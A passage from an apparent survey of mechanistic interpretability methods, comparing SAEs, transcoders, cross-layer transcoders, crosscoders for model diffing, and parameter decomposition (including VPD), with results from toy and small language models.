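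Transcoder labels also stayed accurate at lower activations than SAE labels did. This matters because SAE labels often fit only the strongest activations, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Transcoders showed about as much absorption as SAEs, although this measurement was noisy, and their latents fired at similar frequencies.

SAEs and transcoders differ in their encoder's input as well as their prediction target. The SAE encodes the MLP's output, while the transcoder encodes the MLP's input, which is one step closer to the text. Because labels describe text, some of the transcoder's gain may come from this difference in input. Its advantage in fuzzing was also smaller in the larger models, falling from about 12 points in Pythia 160M to 4 in Gemma 2 2B, though the dictionaries differed in size too.

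### Recovering known neurons

The Sparse Transformer, the small story model with a top-k limit on active neurons, allows a direct test of whether a transcoder finds the model's own parts, which a label score cannot show. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which determines when it fires, and a vector that it adds to the output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct number active at once (eight). For each neuron, they found the learned direction closest to its output vector.

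The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would typically reach about 0.24. The transcoder also matched the layer's output better, with a normalised squared error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the SAE. This is surprising because the SAE receives the output it has to reproduce, while the transcoder must predict it from the layer's input.

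The SAE did poorly, learning directions other than the neuron vectors, even though each output of this layer is a sum of at most eight neuron vectors, as an SAE assumes, and the dictionary had room for every neuron. So even when the sparsity assumption is true, reconstructing activations may not recover the parts that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can use geometrically convenient directions, while a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across many inputs.

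The transcoder's success is weaker evidence about ordinary models. The researchers built this network to be sparse, so the method's main assumption held by construction, and a transcoder with eight active latents has nearly the same equation as the layer. To reduce this advantage, they tried other sparsity rules and numbers of active latents. With four active latents, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE. But the network was still sparse in all these tests, and an ordinary MLP may have no sparse units to recover. Even in this sparse network, the typical match was far from exact, since a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

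### Memorised inputs

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately and still compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer needs two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same solution. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a latent that fires on this input and outputs all three absolute values at once, although the layer handles each number separately.

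The reason is the same as for "red square". Handling the repeated input with separate latents takes three latents and gives an L1 norm of 3, while the memorised latent handles it alone with an L1 norm of √3, about 1.73. Olah found that such latents form only if the data contains repetition and the training rewards sparsity, and that more of either makes them more likely.

Text corpora contain many repeated passages, such as software licences and famous quotations. A latent for one of them would be easy to label and would score very well. It would be correct if the model had memorised the passage, but the transcoder could learn it even if the model had not. A transcoder's readable latents may therefore not reflect the model's computation, even though the transcoder is trained to imitate it.

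Olah tested a possible remedy that compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. Changing the first number affects only the first output in the real layer, but all three outputs in a transcoder with the memorised latent. Penalising this difference removed the memorised latent, although some of the other latents ended up slightly rotated. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. He also expects superposition to blur these responses in real models, so a transcoder that matched them perfectly would be matching noise as well.

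### Writing to all later layers

Models often carry a concept through several layers and strengthen it along the way. Separate transcoders then learn a similar latent in every layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer m is

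ŷ(m) = Σₗ Σᵢ fᵢ(l) dᵢ(l→m), with l running from 1 to m

where fᵢ(l) is the value of latent i in layer l, and dᵢ(l→m) is the direction it writes in layer m.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million latents. They then replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence, the replacement gave the same next token half the time. An average path from the prompt to the prediction had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. The cross-layer latents also got better interpretability scores.

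Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then kept strengthening each other. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model does use this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

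*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this problem on a network with a known computation. The network receives four on-off inputs, a to d, and outputs whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer detects the two differences, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Separate transcoders did learn a second-layer latent that combined the differences.

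The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all of a latent's directions joined into one long vector. If a latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3, whereas nine separate latents would have a total length of 9. So once an early latent is active, it can write to later layers with little extra penalty. This may not be the whole explanation, since one researcher who penalised each layer's direction separately on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how many latents were active in each layer.

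Language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from a common software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them made Gemma write "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents, which made it look as though Gemma had simply memorised the licence.

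"Present-tense verbs" and "memorised licence" are both readable explanations, but they lead to different predictions about unfamiliar text. Results on the new prompts support the verb latents, which also affect what Gemma writes outside the licence. These results don't establish how Gemma handles the licence itself, because nobody has a complete account of that computation to compare them with.

### One dictionary for two models

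A crosscoder learns one set of latents for several sets of activations, which can come from different layers or different models. For models A and B, with activations xᴬ and xᴮ on the same token, the equations are

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Each crosscoder latent has one value but a separate direction in each model, or in each layer if the crosscoder spans layers instead. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes crosscoders that reconstruct the layers they read from those that predict later layers, which generalise transcoders. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), crosscoders can show which features persist unchanged from layer to layer and which later computation modifies.

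The shared dictionary does not guarantee that a latent combines information from many layers. *fmxcoders* reports that the latents of standard crosscoders write to all layers fairly evenly, but that only one or two layers typically determine when a latent fires. These latents mostly detect surface patterns, such as digits. Latents that draw on several layers were more likely to detect concepts such as US states and cities. Here too, the dictionary's design affects which kinds of concepts researchers find.

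When researchers compare two models, they look for latents whose direction has near-zero length in one of them. Such a latent helps reconstruct only the other model's activations, so it may represent a concept that only that model has. This is a promising way to study ontology because both models process the same text and share the same encoder. A regularity that exists only in the text should appear in both models' activations, so it should not produce a latent specific to one model.

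### Private latents that came from the penalty

The L1 penalty can make a concept shared by two models look exclusive to one. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Many were artefacts, which the researchers trace to two mechanisms.

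In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that is weak in one model. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, and the true direction for its concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. With λ = 0.4, the penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, or 0.2. The chat direction keeps a length of 0.8, but the base direction drops to zero, so the concept wrongly appears to be missing from the base model.

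In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept between different latents. A shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model has an L1 penalty of 2 when it fires at strength 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so splitting the concept does not change the L1 loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

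To detect these artefacts, the researchers measured how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model. They multiplied the latent's chat direction by a number β and chose the β that best fitted the base activations xⱼ over many tokens j:

minimise Σⱼ ‖β fᵢ(xⱼ) dᵢ − xⱼ‖²

They did the same for the chat model and divided the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

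To identify the mechanism, they split each activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error. If shrinkage removed the base direction, the concept remains in the base model's error, so the ratio for the errors is high. If decoupling moved the concept to other latents, it appears in the base reconstruction, so the ratio for the reconstructions is high. They called a latent truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet these criteria. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents.

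A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which sets a top-k limit across a batch of tokens, largely avoided both problems. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a direction, so a weak one can survive. It also limits the number of active latents, and a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together use two places within that limit where a shared latent would use one. The crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents.

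Minder and colleagues then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to chat, ranked them by the relative lengths of their directions, and split the ranking in half. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that did the most to close the gap.

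One BatchTopK latent responds to questions about Gemma's own feelings. It activated strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?" Another fires when the user states something false. In this experiment, the artefacts were generally less readable than the real differences, so artefacts do not always look more human. The crosscoder also missed much of what chat training changed. Over full replies, its reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its latents did.

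### Models with different designs and training

Crosscoders can also compare separately trained models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model. A standard crosscoder reduces the error for both models together, which favours shared latents. To counter this, the researchers reserved 5% of the latents for differences by letting each one read from and write to only one model.

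A latent private to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A latent private to Llama produced claims of American superiority. To check whether these latents were private, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each latent's direction. Neither direction had a similar effect in the other model.

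This is fairly good evidence that the two models represent some things differently, and the differences are what one would expect from their origins. But the reserved latents are private to one model by design, and most of them matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers searched the labels for potentially concerning concepts, so the examples they report were bound to be familiar. The result also varied between training runs. The latent for the party's positions appeared in every run, but the one for American superiority was missing from some.

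Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that a latent found in only one model does not show that only that model has the concept. For example, Llama can know the party's positions without having a single direction that makes it adopt them. Crosscoders therefore compare how models represent concepts, which is only part of comparing what they understand. The researchers also do not claim to know whether these latents came from the training text or from deliberate training.

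Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small models with different designs on the same code, scientific papers and stories. One was dense, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Their best crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 private to the dense model and 910 private to the mixture of experts. This suggests that a model's design can affect its features even when the training text stays the same, but the researchers did not examine what the latents meant.

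The number of latents the models share is also hard to determine. In a standard crosscoder, many latents had vectors of similar length in both models, but the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. However, separately trained models can represent the same concept in unrelated directions, so low similarity between the directions is not good evidence that the concepts differ.

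Further training seems to create few new latents. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a small student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. They trained one crosscoder on the original student, the trained student and the teacher. In three experiments, the trained student had no latents of its own. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 latents that belonged mainly to them, and the student acquired none of these. The firing rates of more than 98% of the student's frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, close to the teacher's rate.

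On this evidence, the student learned to use its existing concepts differently. But the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, or about 0.5% to 1.4% in squared length. A new feature that accounted for a small part of that difference would hardly affect the crosscoder's loss, so the crosscoder could easily miss it.

### Closer to the computation, or the same bias again

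The higher readability of transcoders has two plausible explanations. The first is that language models compute with human concepts, so a dictionary that follows the computation more closely should have clearer labels. The Sparse Transformer supports this explanation, since its neurons are readable and a transcoder recovers them better than an SAE does. The transcoder labels that stay accurate at weaker activations are also consistent with it.

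The other explanation is that transcoders repeat the biases of SAEs. Both methods reward sparse codes, treat each token separately and learn from human text, and researchers score their labels in the same way. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random networks can score about as well as SAEs on trained ones, so a higher score for transcoders is weak evidence by itself. Cross-layer transcoders scored better than separate transcoders in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, but they can skip steps that the model performs, so a dictionary can become more readable while describing the computation less accurately.

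The strongest sign of an unfamiliar ontology comes from arithmetic. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found latents for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which feed latents for answers ending in 5. Other latents work in parallel on the approximate size of the answer. Each part has a simple description, but together they don't follow the column-by-column method taught in schools. When the researchers intervened on latents in their case studies, the effects were usually what they expected, which is some evidence that Claude works this way.

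The labels were less reliable. From text examples alone, the researchers concluded that a latent represented answers ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected the mistake by testing the latent on every sum in the range they studied. No complete list of inputs exists for a latent labelled "harmful request", so a similar mistake would be much harder to find.

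## Parameter decomposition

Researchers train SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, which have their own weights, to fit a model's activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's existing weights into parts. It is a useful check on readability because it does not reward a part for describing activations well. If that reward makes latents look human, the parts of the weights should look different.

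### Why split the weights?

Activations are the results of the computation that the weights perform. The rectangle network computes the perimeter with two weights, (2, 2), and nothing in them corresponds to the shapes, such as "roughly square", that an SAE would find.

A transcoder follows the computation more closely but has a different form from the layer it imitates. It usually has many more hidden units, so it can compute things that the layer could not. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that researchers would already need a fairly clear idea of the model's computation to choose a substitute that works the same way. By contrast, any combination of pieces of the original weights is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

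There is no obvious way to divide weights, though. The pair (2, 2) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and also of (5, −1) and (−3, 3). Parameter decomposition chooses among such splits by requiring that the pieces add up to the original weights, that the network needs as few as possible on any one input, and that each piece is simple. This is still a sparsity prior, but it concerns which weights the network needs rather than how compactly a code describes an activation.

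### From attributions to random removal

Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each piece is a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output, keeps the k pieces with the highest estimates, and trains the pieces so that these k alone reproduce the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this method. Each piece uses as much memory as the original network, the method works only for a narrow range of settings (including k), and gradients are often a poor guide to what removing a piece would do.

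Bushnaq and colleagues' method uses small pieces of single weight matrices and replaces the gradient estimate with causal importance. A piece is causally unimportant on an input if removing any amount of it, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, doesn't change the network's output. Nobody can test every combination, so they removed random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces during training. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that the attribution-based version struggled with.

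A related method, local loss landscape decomposition, looks for directions in weight space without splitting the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the method as finding directions that can rebuild the gradient of a measure of output change for each input. A top-k rule keeps the number of directions per input small.

Christensen and Smith applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 Small, using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's pieces made the model less likely to name his sport and hardly affected its answer for the other athlete. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in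 golf, so the pieces seem to hold the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

Two sentences are too few to justify labeling these pieces "basketball" and "golf." In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out that the sentences use only a few directions in activation space, and training leaves the pieces arbitrary in the others. When they decomposed a 12-layer model using only two prompts, removing any of the resulting pieces severely damaged the model's performance on unrelated text.

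### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to decompose a whole language model, apart from the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each product u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an input x, it outputs (v_c · x) u_c, so its output depends only on the input's component along v_c and lies along u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

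A second network estimates the causal importance g_c of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. It takes as input the activations from all layers and all tokens in the passage, including tokens after the one being scored. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

Training then tests these estimates by running the model with some of its weights weakened or removed. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

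m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength between nothing and full, and the same applies to Δ. The loss measures how far the masked model's predictions diverge from the original's.

The stochastic method draws each r_c at random, which rarely produces the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained this way could give worse-than-random predictions under badly chosen masks. VPD therefore also searches for the most damaging values of r_c and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

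Two penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low. The first sums the importances, each raised to a power p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the sum gradually approaches a count. The second grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is important. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on s tokens in a batch, this penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). That expression is about 9,970 for one subcomponent with two unrelated functions, each on 500 tokens, but totals about 8,970 for two subcomponents with one function each. The count is 1,000 either way, so without the second penalty there would be no reason to separate the functions.

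The search for damaging masks also needs limits. In a network with superposition, even idle circuits add a little noise. Suppose that 1,000 idle subcomponents each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some value, with equally many of each sign, so that their effects cancel. A search that removed only the negative ones would shift the value by 5, even though all of them are idle on that input. To prevent this, the researchers evaluate VPD using the same r_c for every passage in a batch, so that the search has to find faults that affect many inputs.

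### Why narrow pieces fail the test

A decomposition could memorise the data if its unneeded pieces did not have to be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate piece for every input, built to give the model's output on that input and marked as unimportant on all others. Keeping only the important piece for each input would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but the pieces would not reflect how the model works.

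The rectangle network can't be decomposed into separate pieces for tall, square and wide rectangles. Suppose each piece equals (2, 2) and is important only for its own kind. For a 4 by 4 square, the "square" piece alone gives the correct perimeter, 16. The other two pieces are supposedly unimportant here, so including them shouldn't change the output, but it raises it to 48. Other weights don't work either, because the "tall" piece would have to give zero for both a 4 by 4 square and an 8 by 2 rectangle, and only (0, 0) does this.

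The same argument rules out a separate piece for "red square", the compound that a sparsity penalty favours in an SAE. In activation space, a red square equals a red circle plus a blue square minus a blue circle. A piece of a weight matrix is linear, so if it outputs zero for red circles, blue squares and blue circles, it also outputs zero for red squares. The argument allows a separate piece for red, because red squares and red circles can share it.

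Splitting one piece into two half-strength copies does not help, because the network needs both halves and the penalty goes up. A larger SAE dictionary can nearly always lower the loss by adding narrower latents, but in VPD the model's own weights limit how much this kind of splitting can lower the loss.

The protection is exact only for a linear layer whose output must stay exactly the same, while training on a language model tolerates small changes. It also permits narrow pieces when contexts occupy independent directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey found a subcomponent that is active on indentation in CSS, the language for styling web pages, but not on indentation in Python. They suspect that it encodes some information about the CSS context. This may be a real distinction in the model, but the frequency penalty would favour such a split wherever the weights allowed it.

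### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table shows the prediction loss without Δ with different sets of subcomponents present. The right-hand column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

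| Subcomponents present | Validation loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model, but the few hundred that count as important at a token leave out much of what the model does. The 8% to 27% is comparable to the 10% that OpenAI's largest SAE recovered on GPT-4. That SAE replaced the activations of only one layer, while VPD covers all four layers of a far smaller model.

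The decomposition is only partly robust to damaging masks. The masked model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would score about 8, so the 160-step search produced confidently wrong predictions by removing only supposedly unimportant weights. Some of this divergence may be harmless noise that any network in superposition would show. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is necessary, but they suspect that substantially more is achievable.

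The evidence against feature splitting is better. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive, meaning active at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. The figure of about 10,000 live subcomponents for the main decomposition is not comparable with these counts, because it defines "alive" as having an average importance above one in a million.

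Even when the number of subcomponents is steady, the subcomponents themselves can differ between runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read, 0.48 for the directions they write, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final predictions reached only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, VPD may determine how many subcomponents to divide the model into, but not which ones.

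The low agreement also weakens another test of splitting, which measured how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one. In a transcoder, 57% of latents did, compared with only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all, so few of them could have had two.

Agreement seems better on narrow tasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They also used ordinary text, with a catch-all piece for everything the prompts do not need. Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the directions the subcomponents read. Of the 77 subcomponents found for the two prompts together, 69 also appeared when they decomposed the model for one prompt at a time.

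### Comparison with transcoders

When the researchers trained each method in its usual way, VPD increased the prediction loss less than transcoders did at the same level of sparsity, no matter how they counted active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train on the output of one layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders increased the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

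These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on activations from the original model, and when they were given activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained on altered activations also did badly on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying each layer. VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the tests. A method can therefore have a lower prediction loss and still describe the model's computation less accurately, so the loss alone is not a reason to prefer either method.

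Bushnaq and colleagues measured readability by intruder detection, with a language model as the judge. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on final predictions. They did this well only when the researchers counted a subcomponent as active if its importance exceeded 0.1, and lower thresholds gave much worse scores. Ignoring the small importances is reasonable, since it raised the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, but it makes the score depend on a choice made after training.

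VPD finds readable parts without aiming to reconstruct activations, so readable parts do not depend on that goal. This gives limited support to inherited readability, because the two methods still share a preference for sparsity, a human corpus and a language-model judge. The comparison also lacks a model with random weights, which would show how much those shared choices contribute.

### What the subcomponents do

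The researchers looked most closely at the attention part of the second layer, where each token forms a query and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens. The token attends to those whose keys match best, and value and output matrices then carry information from them. The table lists some of the subcomponents in this part of the layer.

| Matrix | Where the subcomponent is important |
|---|---|
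| Query | Forms of "to be" and similar verbs, mostly after "it" or "there" |
| Key | The word "it" |
| Key | "There", "here" and "it", when such a verb follows |
| Value | "And", "or", "but" and "&" |
| Value | Words for times and places, such as "December" and "South" |
| Output | Openings of texts, especially scientific papers |
| Key | Punctuation, line breaks, brackets and some common words (16% of tokens) |
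| Key | The first few tokens of a text |
| Query | Almost everywhere (96.7% of tokens) |
| Key | Almost everywhere (99.8% of tokens) |

Most of these have simple names, and some correspond to grammatical categories, but the grammatical names can suggest more precision than the mechanism has. The query for "to be" and the key for "it" together respond to phrases such as "it is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing, but they also respond to "it is mine", and a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The key for "there" and "here" has part of the same function, so the model has two overlapping mechanisms where a grammarian would make a clear distinction.

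The almost always active query and key subcomponents make each token attend to the ones just before it, because their interaction is strong when two tokens are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart. No ordinary word names this mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Someone studying the heads one at a time would see several partial versions of the mechanism, and reading text snippets would not reveal it, because the subcomponents are active on almost all text.

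When paired with the key for punctuation and line breaks, the same query also makes tokens attend to an earlier boundary in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. Because the query's effect depends on the key it is paired with, no label for the query alone could describe that effect. This is some evidence against the strong feature hypothesis, under which every part has a meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

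These examples may not be typical. The second layer had only 848 live subcomponents, compared with between 1,943 and 3,709 in the others, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is somewhat faulty. Some of the layer's other subcomponents have automatic labels such as "fires universally on most tokens", and one is labeled as having no clear pattern.

Splitting the weights even more finely gives similarly mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used a language model to describe when removing a single weight changes a model's predictions, then checked each description on new text. In models with few nonzero weights, between 12% and 31% of weights had one short description that held up, a larger share than in ordinary dense models. So sparse weights, like sparse neurons, are easier to describe, but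 most still have no such description.

### A readable explanation that leaves out most of the computation

Given "The princess lost", the four-layer model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To explain this, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make the same prediction with all the others removed. They found six, which form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female from the token "princess" to the token "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and prepares the model to predict a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

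A person would give this kind of explanation, and it is partly right. Removing one subcomponent on the first path from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But when the researchers let other subcomponents return in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. So the model's prediction also depends on many subcomponents that the explanation leaves out as unimportant, including some that suppress competing predictions.

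When the researchers required the explanation to survive such combinations, the smallest set had 150 subcomponents. It kept the probability at 0.443 under damaging masks, so even this set is incomplete. The two paths are still its strongest contributors to "her", but the researchers do not claim to understand the rest. Much of the six-part version's clarity comes from what the selection removed, which is a form of manufactured readability. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in any circuit found by removing everything else at once, which would include many explanations built from SAE latents.

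Changing a subcomponent is a more direct test of its label. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of subcomponents specific to "numpy" and "pandas". The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition was not trained to make this edit possible, so the result is strong evidence that the subcomponents do what their labels suggest. However, the test involved short memorised phrases, which are about the easiest case to label.

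### Larger models

The readable results come from small models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B. The VPD subcomponents scored 0.20 in intruder detection, the same as guessing. The paper's own method, which learns a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the decomposition, scored 0.62. Each latent switches one piece of the weight matrix on or off, and the active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output.

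VPD probably failed to decompose this matrix properly, so its results don't establish that the weights of a larger model are unreadable until a dictionary of activations makes them look human. Its subcomponents were active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the new method. VPD learns from the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix in a deep model. When Cao and colleagues also trained VPD to reproduce the matrix's own output, its subcomponents became more readable and more distinct, though still less so than those of the new method.

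The new method also brings back the biases of SAEs. It trains the dictionary to reconstruct activations, and uses the same top-k rule to decide which latents and which pieces of the weights are active. We therefore cannot tell from its higher score whether the human-looking parts come from Gemma or from the dictionary. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so splitting weights and fitting activations are less distinct than the names suggest.

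### Which biases remain

VPD doesn't reward compact descriptions of activations, which removes most of the advantage of compounds and of narrow latents along a curve. It also allows a subcomponent to be active in both the positive and negative directions. One subcomponent in the four-layer model is positive on words such as "the" and negative on words with more content, a contrast an SAE would need two latents to represent. The drawback is that some subcomponents seem to do unrelated jobs on their positive and negative sides.

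Parameter decomposition still favours sparsity, but more mildly. Its penalty depends on how often the model needs a subcomponent, not on how strongly the subcomponent acts, so it does not shrink weak effects as an L1 penalty does. Subcomponents that the model always needs can survive, as the query and key for recent tokens did. But the penalty still favours rare, specialised parts, which are also the easiest to name.

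Working token by token matters less in parameter decomposition than in an SAE, because the loss covers the predictions for a whole passage and the network that estimates importance can use context. But importance is still a separate number at each token, so a subcomponent that is important throughout a document adds to the penalty on every token. The method for combining subcomponents into larger mechanisms also groups only those that are important at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different places in a text, as the queries and keys of an attention head often do.

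VPD can still merge variables that the model keeps separate if they always occur together in the corpus. Suppose again that every text with American spelling gives temperatures in Fahrenheit, and that one weight matrix reads the two facts along separate directions and passes them to different circuits. On this corpus, a single subcomponent that reads both directions and writes both results would do the same job as two, with a lower penalty. No mask could reveal the mistake, because the data never contains one fact without the other. VPD would find two subcomponents only if the facts passed through different matrices or appeared separately in some texts.

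A language model also still writes the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to describe each subcomponent in about eight words, based on up to 30 snippets and statistics about the tokens involved. It missed that two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text. Position in a text is a simple variable, but it is hard to recognise when one is looking for what the words in the snippets have in common.
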